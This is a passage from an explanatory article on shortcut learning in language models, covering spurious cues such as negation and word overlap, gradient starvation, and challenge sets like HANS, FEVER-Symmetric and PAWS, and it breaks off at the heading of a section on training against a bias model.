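# Shortcut learning in language models, and ensembles that reduce it in predictions and in attention

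## What a shortcut is and why training settles on it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches the right answer using a cue that has no necessary connection to the task. For instance, a film-review classifier may rely on the name of a well-liked director, and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may rely on the word "not". Accuracy stays high and nobody notices the problem as long as the cue and the right answer occur together, but accuracy can fall to the level of guessing when they no longer do. Other names for the problem include dataset bias, annotation artifacts and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious movements. "Bias" in this literature usually means reliance on cues in a dataset, not social prejudice.

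*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut by sorting decision rules, which are mappings from inputs to outputs, according to the tests they pass. Most decision rules do not even fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes this in-distribution (ID) test but fails an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, where the examples differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution passes both tests.

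Their toy example used images of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it dropped to random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no ID test can show which one a network has learned. The data also doesn't mark shape as the right rule. If the task had been to report an object's location, shape would have been the distraction. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task, and an OOD test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue and keeps the task the same. A model can also fail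 on unfamiliar data for reasons other than shortcuts, such as new vocabulary.

Much of the evidence on language models comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "A woman is playing the violin on a station platform" contradicts the hypothesis "The woman is not making music". A model can reach that label by matching "playing the violin" with "making music" and applying the negation. But Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data, though not in text written under more natural conditions. A model that uses the shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will also label this pair correctly. If the hypothesis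 is changed to "The woman is not asleep", the right label becomes entailment, but the shortcut still gives contradiction. Researchers build challenge sets from pairs on which a shortcut fails. A well-known one, HANS, targets word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

### Which correlations are spurious

A cue can serve as a shortcut only if it carries some information about the label. This means that P(y | cue) ≠ P(y), or that the labels of examples containing the cue are distributed differently from the labels overall, which can be checked by counting. But this condition also holds for many cues that are not shortcuts. "Excellent" correlates with positive reviews because reviewers use the word to express approval, and a model that gave it no weight would classify reviews less accurately.

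Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In their example, a competent speaker does not judge a review's sentiment from the word "amazing" alone, because it also appears under negation, in sarcasm and in metaphor. They defined a competency problem as one in which P(y | x) is uniform for every single feature x, so that all the information lies in how features combine. They conceded that "amazing" is a useful cue for anyone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, but called it a red herring for their own goal of building a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

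They also worked out how such correlations get into data. Suppose the true distribution is balanced, but people who write or select examples throw out a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. The share of positive labels among examples with the word is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.2, that is about 56 percent instead of 50. If the word occurs 100 times in a dataset, this difference is indistinguishable from noise (the z-statistic is about 1.1). With 10,000 occurrences, the z-statistic is about 11. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the artifact just as strong and makes it easier to detect, and presumably easier to learn.

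Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, with a threshold strict enough to allow for its 28,000 vocabulary items. A great many words failed, including unlikely ones such as "for" and "to" (which lean towards neutral) and "there" and "near" (towards entailment). They then gave a fine-tuned model single words on their own. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it against the 50 with the weakest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledged, so this measures the model's leaning towards a label and not how it treats the word in a real sentence.

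Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the criterion groups together different kinds of correlation. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive labels if the reviewers happen to like pizza. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label is counterfactually invariant to "pizza", meaning that intervening on that word does not change the label, but it is not invariant to "amazing".

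Eisenstein made the point precise with a toy grammar that generates a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. If reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, a positive adjective signals a positive review 90 percent of the time. The adjective and the negation would each carry no information on their own only if reviewers wrote "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", which real reviewers don't do. Even in that balanced dataset, swapping the adjective would still flip the label. A label can therefore depend on a word without correlating with it, and the reverse is also possible. Eisenstein concluded that correlation is necessary for spuriousness in the causal sense but not sufficient, and that somebody who knows the task has to judge whether the label should depend on the word. The sentiment of a film review, for example, should not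 change with the names of the actors, even where the two correlate.

Eisenstein's definition is the better one. The uniformity criterion is sensible for a test set meant to measure how a model combines words, but as a definition of a spurious cue it would classify most of the vocabulary as spurious. His own criterion is hard to apply because nobody has a full causal model of open-ended text, and he admits that it gives an awkward result for negation, the best-known NLI cue. Negation does affect the label, since deleting "not" from the violin hypothesis turns contradiction into entailment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues more generally that features like this, to which the label is not invariant, are the more common kind in language tasks. The problem with "not" is that a model gives it too much weight in isolation, and a method that taught the model to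 ignore the word altogether would do harm. The definition remains unsettled, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticizes the field for lacking a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### From a sentence pair to a label

Most of the classifiers in this literature are transformers such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Pre-training teaches the model to predict missing words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further on labelled examples of one task, here NLI pairs. The model picks up shortcuts like "not" mainly during fine-tuning, because that is when it first sees the labels.

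The model splits the pair into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, which every layer revises. Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the first token receives. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

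Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d keeps them in a workable range. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Exponentiation makes the weights lopsided quickly. If one token out of twelve has a scaled score of 3 and the others have 0, that one token gets about 65 percent of the weight.

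For classification, BERT puts a special token, CLS, that doesn't represent any word in front of the pair. The classifier receives this token's vector from the last layer, so anything that influences the label must reach the CLS position through attention, either directly or through other tokens. A head that gives "not" most of the weight in the CLS row supplies the classifier with that cue and little else, which is why some methods work directly on attention as well as on predictions.

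A final linear layer turns the CLS vector into three numbers called logits, z, one per label, and another softmax turns them into probabilities p. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(correct label). The loss on an example is about 1.10 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the three labels, and about 0.11 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9.

### Why gradient descent takes the easy cue

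Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and that effect passes through the logits. For cross-entropy with a softmax the derivative is short:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

Here the target yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the signal on each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. At the start, with p = 1/3 everywhere, the correct logit gets a signal of size 0.67. Suppose the model then learns that "not" goes with contradiction, and this cue alone raises the probability of the correct label to 0.9. The signal on that logit shrinks to 0.1, and so does the signal reaching the rest of the network, including the weights that might have learned to compare "playing the violin" with "making music". Training on this pair now changes those weights very little, even though the model could still learn the comparison from it.

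Exceptions to the cue push its weight the other way. Suppose the cue is right in nine pairs out of ten, and the model has come to give 0.9 probability to the label the cue predicts. In the tenth pair that label is wrong, and the signal on the contradiction logit is 0.9 with the opposite sign. This cancels the signals of 0.1 from the other nine pairs, so the weight on the cue stops growing. After that, the model can lower the loss only by using something other than the cue. Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, but "slow down" would be more accurate for cues with exceptions. The difference hardly matters for a cue that is nearly always right in training.

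*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, for the case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyzed it in a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its parameters, with two classes and two features. Each feature has a strength s, and z* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that strengthening the first feature leaves the second less well learned. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy whenever the first feature is the stronger and the two overlap in the training examples. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on two curved clusters of points, then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the clusters. The network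 stopped using the vertical axis, and longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not make it use that axis again.

Their better-known result comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. Plain cross-entropy training reached 23.7 percent accuracy on the test, compared with 73.0 percent when the images were grayscale. This is a clear case of a shortcut but weak evidence for starvation in particular. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so digit shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time, and colour was the more reliable feature in training. Even a statistically ideal learner would have relied on it. Stronger evidence comes from a penalty on the size of the logits, which Pezeshki and colleagues designed to stop one feature from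 starving another. It raised test accuracy to 68.4 percent while the network still learned colour. However, they tuned the penalty with access to the test environment, so this result shows what is possible more than what a user could expect.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks take the easy feature even when it is no better than the hard one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They stacked two pictures into one image, with a handwritten zero above a car for one class and a handwritten one above a truck for the other. The digits alone are enough to classify the image, and the vehicles are nearly enough (a network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4 percent). After training networks on the stacked images, they shuffled one half at a time. Shuffling the digits destroyed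 the networks' performance, while shuffling the vehicles changed neither performance nor the distribution of the logits.

A second experiment used a simple feature that allowed 95 percent accuracy with a single linear boundary, and complex features that allowed 100 percent but needed a boundary of several pieces. The networks settled at about 95 percent and ignored the complex features, although they had the capacity to learn them and did so perfectly once the researchers removed the simple one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that demonstrations of this kind rely on semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no rigorous general definition. Real text may not divide so neatly into simple and complex features.

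In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated inputs of 100 numbers by multiplying each of two hidden features by its own direction and scale, then adding the results. The core feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time. The shortcut feature agreed no more often than that, but the researchers gave it a larger scale, which adds no information and so would not affect an ideal classifier. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and measured how much more each one relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier would.

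When both features were 90 percent predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut was only 85 percent predictive but its scale was 64 times that of the core feature, they still over-relied on it, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed almost no such bias. A theoretical analysis of two-layer networks found no bias in the linear case, but found that networks with the usual ReLU nonlinearity favour the more available of two equally predictive features. The analysis relies on several approximations, but it agrees with the experiments. It suggests that removing the most obvious correlations from a dataset will not remove the networks' tendency to favour more available features.

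Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises as its correlation with the true label rises. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls availability much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and uses a proxy, the length of the bit string whose parity the model has to compute.

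None of these experiments used text, so applying their results to language models relies partly on analogy. The analogy is plausible because the word "not" is, by any reasonable measure, a more available feature than entailment. The word is a single token, and one attention head can carry it to the CLS position. To detect entailment, the model must match phrases across two sentences and then apply whatever negation or quantifier governs them, which probably takes several heads and layers.

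Averaging several trained networks does not prevent shortcut learning. When Shah and colleagues tried this on their datasets, the combined model still relied only on the simplest feature because every member had learned that same feature. The members of an ensemble need to be deliberately made different. In a product of experts, for example, one member uses the shortcut from the start, so the other member does little to reduce the training loss by learning it again.

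## Sentence-pair tasks: the cues models used and the tests that exposed them

To build an ensemble member that relies on a shortcut, researchers need to know which shortcuts the data contains. Between 2018 and 2020 they documented several in NLI, fact verification and paraphrase detection, which all involve comparing two sentences. A model could sometimes predict the label from one sentence alone, or do well just by checking whether the two sentences shared words. The models in these studies are now old, but later work on debiasing adopted the studies' test sets.

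### Answering from half of the input

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should barely beat one that always guesses the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple program that uses words and two-word sequences but otherwise ignores word order. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset made by the same procedure with more varied kinds of text, a hypothesis-only classifier reached 53.9 percent on familiar genres and 52.3 percent on new ones, compared with about 35 percent for guessing.

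The hypotheses contained cues to their labels because of how crowdworkers wrote them. For each premise, which in SNLI was the caption of a Flickr photo, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers relied on a few habits to do this quickly. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument" or an exact number to "at least". For neutral, they added a plausible detail, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a reason ("because"). For contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They paired the sample premise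 "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the words most typical of entailment.

To rank the words, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which is zero when a word and a label are independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

The classifier must have combined many weak cues to reach 67 percent, because none of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions. Hypothesis length was also informative. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60 percent of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

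Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing and checked ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only neural network reached 69.0 percent on SNLI and 55.5 percent on MNLI, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. They counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in hypotheses labelled contradiction, and three of the ten words most indicative of that label referred to sleep. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote from scratch, but datasets made in other ways also contained cues. In one, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, which often broke the grammar of the non-entailed sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared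 with 20 percent of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can learn world knowledge as well as artifacts. On a dataset about the properties of participants in events, it reached 86.6 percent accuracy, while the best published result for models given both sentences was then 80.6 percent. Some of the dataset's hypotheses can be judged without a premise. For example, "Experts were sentient" is probably true, and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias from artifacts. The dataset still doesn't test whether a model can relate the hypothesis to the premise.

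A hypothesis-only classifier shows which cues are in the data, but a model that receives both sentences might ignore them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" ones, which it had not. Of the three strong models they tested on both sentences, the best scored 93.4 percent on Easy and 72.7 percent on Hard in SNLI, and 87.6 and 64.1 percent on the familiar genres of MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that explanation, but Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. The fastText classifier gets every Hard example wrong by definition, so a model that gets 72.7 percent of them right must be using the premise much of the time.

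*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and XLNet, on MNLI after deleting the premises from the test examples. All three scored between 35 and 36 percent, the same as guessing the most common label, while an older recurrent network reached 45 percent. The paper interprets this as evidence that the transformers did not exploit the artifacts, but that conclusion is too strong. Ordinary NLI training data contains nothing like a pair without a premise, and a model that gave every such input the same label would get this score even if it relied too much on "not" when a premise was present.

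### Claims and evidence in FEVER

FEVER, a dataset for fact verification, had the same problem. Each example pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, and the system must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and was only about 8 points behind the leading system in the dataset's competition, which did read the evidence. Stronger models gained more from the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5 percent for RoBERTa with claims alone and 88.9 percent with claims and evidence.

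The cue came from the way annotators produced false claims, which was to alter true ones, often by adding a negation. Schuster and colleagues looked for such phrases with local mutual information:

LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) · log [p(label | phrase) / p(label)]

The first factor keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. "Did not" ranked first, with 83 percent of its occurrences in refuted claims, compared with 90 percent for "yet to" and 88 percent for "failed to". World knowledge contributed less. A claim-only network scored 57.3 percent with pre-trained word vectors, which carry some of that knowledge, and 54.1 percent with random ones.

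These phrases say nothing reliable about whether a claim is true. Until July 2019, as Schuster and colleagues point out, it was correct to say that the tennis player Simona Halep had "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title". They built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, on which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair, they wrote a second pair that had the same label but expressed a contrary fact. They then crossed the claims and the evidence, which gave two more pairs with the opposite label:

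| | Evidence describes Tim Roth as an English actor | Evidence describes Tim Roth as an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor." | supports | refutes |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor." | refutes | supports |

Every claim in the set appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. So p(label | phrase) is 0.5 for any phrase in either sentence, and a classifier that reads only one sentence gets half the answers right. The set has 956 pairs, four for each of 239 originals, and excludes the "insufficient" label. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94 percent of the time.

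BERT scored 86.2 percent on ordinary FEVER pairs with the same two labels, but 58.3 percent on the generated pairs. The competition system fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that cues in the claims caused the drop. Another possible cause is that BERT may have relied on facts it learned from Wikipedia during pre-training, which would mislead it here because much of the new evidence is false (Tim Roth is in fact English). Both failures matter for a system that is supposed to judge claims by the evidence it receives, but a low score on FEVER-Symmetric doesn't show whether a model reacted to cues such as "did not" or relied on remembered facts.

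### Word overlap and HANS

A model can also use both sentences and still take a shortcut, by checking only whether they share words. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained no words that were missing from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Crowdworkers seem to have written many entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the words matched. They described three versions of this rule, each of which is a special case of the one above it:

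| Heuristic | What the model assumes a premise entails | A pair on which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

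Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these heuristics because they usually predict the right label. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right in about 89 percent of the cases where it applies. For the other two heuristics, the proportion is about 95 percent. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and keep using the overlap heuristic everywhere else.

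A program generated the sentence pairs in the HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic is "The N₁ P the N₂ V", with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Each of the three heuristics has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails. With 1,000 pairs per template, the set has 30,000 pairs, and in half of them the premise entails the hypothesis. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Where an example depends on a verb taking a particular construction, HANS uses only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI.

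HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor didn't help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. To score a model with three labels, McCoy and colleagues took its most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction instead made little difference.

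BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on the right answer:

| Heuristic | BERT on entailed pairs | BERT on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, and the three older models in the study did so even more consistently. The six figures average about 55 percent, which is close to the score for guessing, but guessing would give about 50 percent in both columns.

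BERT rarely succeeded, and its accuracy varied with the type of sentence pair. On pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", it was right 39 percent of the time. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", it was never right. Yet earlier work had shown that pre-trained BERT could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge, but that fine-tuning on MNLI had not taught it to use that knowledge for inference.

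HANS is harder for people than MNLI is, but that difficulty doesn't seem to explain BERT's low scores, because people made very different errors. Three linguists scored 97 percent. Crowdworkers scored only 76 percent, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 percent) and the rest (77 percent), so they were not following the heuristics.

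### Word order and PAWS

Paraphrase detection offers a similar shortcut. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. In roughly 1,000 pairs, the two questions contain exactly the same words, and about 80 percent of those pairs are paraphrases. Training on this data therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York", an example from *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019).

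Zhang and colleagues made most of the difficult pairs by swapping words. A program labeled each word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as a person, place or organization. It then rebuilt the sentence from left to right, filling each position with one of the original words that had the right label. A language model scored the results, and only the natural-sounding ones, about 3 percent, were kept. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Because most swaps change the meaning, the researchers also produced paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences by translating them into German and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. Five people judged every pair, and the final set contains the 108,463 pairs on which at least four agreed.

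BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5 percent on QQP and 33.5 percent on the 677 PAWS test pairs that come from Quora. Only about 31 percent of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would score nearly the same as BERT. Because of this imbalance, 50 percent is not the right baseline for accuracy on PAWS, although it is on HANS.

Later work used HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS together as OOD tests for debiasing methods. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a BERT model without debiasing scored 84.8 percent on MNLI but 60.2 on HANS, and 87.0 on FEVER but 57.7 on FEVER-Symmetric. On paraphrases, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.4 on QQP and 44.0 on PAWS. The HANS score is higher than in McCoy and colleagues' experiment partly because HANS scores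 vary a good deal between training runs of the same model.

### Why pre-trained models sometimes escape the heuristic

Larger pre-trained models did better on HANS, although nobody had trained them to avoid word overlap. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared several of them after fine-tuning on MNLI or QQP:

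| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Tu and colleagues tested the explanation that a model learns from the few training examples that go against the cue, which they call minority examples. A natural alternative is that pre-training on a huge variety of text lets a model handle patterns that its fine-tuning data lacks. The researchers sorted the non-entailed MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then removed more and more of them from the training set, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. By the time 6.4 percent was gone, most of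 the pre-trained models were close to chance, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large's accuracy stayed higher for slightly longer. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect.

This is convincing evidence that the models needed counterexamples, but it's less clear which ones. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise (McCoy and colleagues found 261, evidently with a stricter criterion). Tu and colleagues removed 6.4 percent of the training data, which is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap. Those pairs probably helped the models too.

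Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data (epochs), while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. These delays are consistent with gradient starvation. A developer who stops training when ID accuracy stops improving may therefore stop before the model has learned the minority examples.

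Accuracy on PAWS improved much less, even though QQP contains 247 relevant pairs, with identical words but different meanings. To see how much data each pattern needs, Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. All models quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90 percent. PAWS sentences are more complex in structure and more than twice as long on average (20.7 words against 9.2) as HANS sentences, which come from 30 templates. A few hundred minority examples may therefore be enough for one pattern and far too few for another. Tu and colleagues also report that training on related datasets at the same time improved accuracy on challenging examples without reducing it on ordinary ones, mainly because the models learned more from the minority examples.

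More recent work with a larger model is consistent with this account. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then on further examples generated by another copy of the model. In one condition, they selected the new examples so that every entailed pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS then fell towards zero. Llama's extensive pre-training didn't prevent this drop once the fine-tuning data contained no exceptions.

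They had expected ordinary synthetic data to do similar damage, since a generator might exaggerate the patterns it had learned, but they found no consistent decline. This may be because complete overlap was more common in the synthetic data but hardly more predictive of entailment. It occurred in 3.9 percent of the synthetic entailed pairs, compared with 1.6 percent of the original ones, but it was also more common in the other synthetic pairs. Among all pairs with complete overlap, 92 percent were entailed in the synthetic data and 90 percent in MNLI.

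### Repairing the data

Models learn shortcuts that work on their training data, so one remedy is to filter out the examples that a shortcut can solve. Gururangan and colleagues considered training only on the Hard part of SNLI and saw two problems. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn the opposite shortcut. Filtering also removes useful examples. The word "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a model still needs to learn that a dog is an animal. The individual examples are correct, and the problem is their distribution. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across labels instead.

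FEVER-Symmetric does this by hand, but Schuster and colleagues considered a training set built that way too expensive. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a related dataset, VitaminC, which contrasts a passage that supports a claim with a similarly worded one that contradicts it. As a cheaper alternative, Schuster and colleagues computed an extra weight for each FEVER training example, chosen to make phrases in the claims as uninformative as possible about the label. A refuted claim with "did not" counted for less relative to a supported one with the same phrase. After weighting, the share of refuted claims among those with "did not" fell from 83 to 35 percent, close to the even split of one third.

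Making the short phrases nearly uninformative did not get BERT to use the evidence properly. Its accuracy on the generated symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. Other cues may explain some of the remaining errors, and so may facts BERT learned from Wikipedia.

Adding counterexamples to the training data produced much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP, and BERT's accuracy on the PAWS test pairs rose from 33.5 to 85.0 percent while its QQP score stayed at 90.5. The gain depended on the model. A simple bag-of-words model improved only from 29.0 to 30.0 percent, while a model that compares words across the two questions without representing their order rose from 33.3 to 67.4 percent. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, which increased the training set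 by about 8 percent. BERT then answered nearly all HANS examples correctly and did no worse on MNLI.

A model may score perfectly on templates it saw in training just by memorizing them. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of training and testing the model on those. Some of the learning transferred. BERT had always been wrong on swapped subjects and objects, and now it was always right, without having seen that template. But when the only passive premises in training were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT got every passive example with entailment wrong, although it had labelled all of them correctly before. When the only passive premises in training did entail the hypothesis, it got every passive example without entailment wrong. In both cases BERT had apparently learned to associate passive premises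 with one label, so the counterexamples to one shortcut had taught it another, much as Gururangan and colleagues feared that filtering would.

McCoy and colleagues also tested the model on another team's sentences, which use comparisons such as "more nasty than" and vocabulary that doesn't appear in HANS. On non-entailed pairs, the additional training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected that accuracy rose less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. Training on PAWS pairs also transferred only partly between Quora and Wikipedia.

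*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes a more general objection, and its subtitle calls the fight against spurious correlations a lost battle. It describes an arms race between models and datasets, and suggests reconsidering the practice of building large training sets. Balancing quickly becomes impractical because the possible word combinations far outnumber the examples. SNLI has about 550,000 examples, but its vocabulary of about 28,000 items allows some 392 million pairs of words. Balancing every word would still leave correlations in pairs of words, and balancing the pairs would leave them in triples and in sentence structures.

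Complete balance would not be desirable either. Suppose "good" and "not" are each equally common in positive and negative film reviews. The phrase "not good" still predicts a negative review, as it should, given its meaning. Balancing this phrase too would remove part of what the model is supposed to learn, and balancing every possible combination of words would leave it nothing to learn. Balancing therefore has to stop somewhere, and we can't tell where from the counts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* cites Eisenstein's conclusion that deciding where to stop requires knowledge of the task.

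The objection rules out a dataset without any correlations, but partial repairs can still help, as the 50-point gain on PAWS shows. Their main limitation is that somebody has to discover the cue and then find a way to produce exceptions to it. Tu and colleagues note that this often takes task-specific knowledge and many hand-written rules. Templates were enough for HANS, but PAWS needed a language model, a translation system and five human judgements per pair.

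## Training against a model of a known bias

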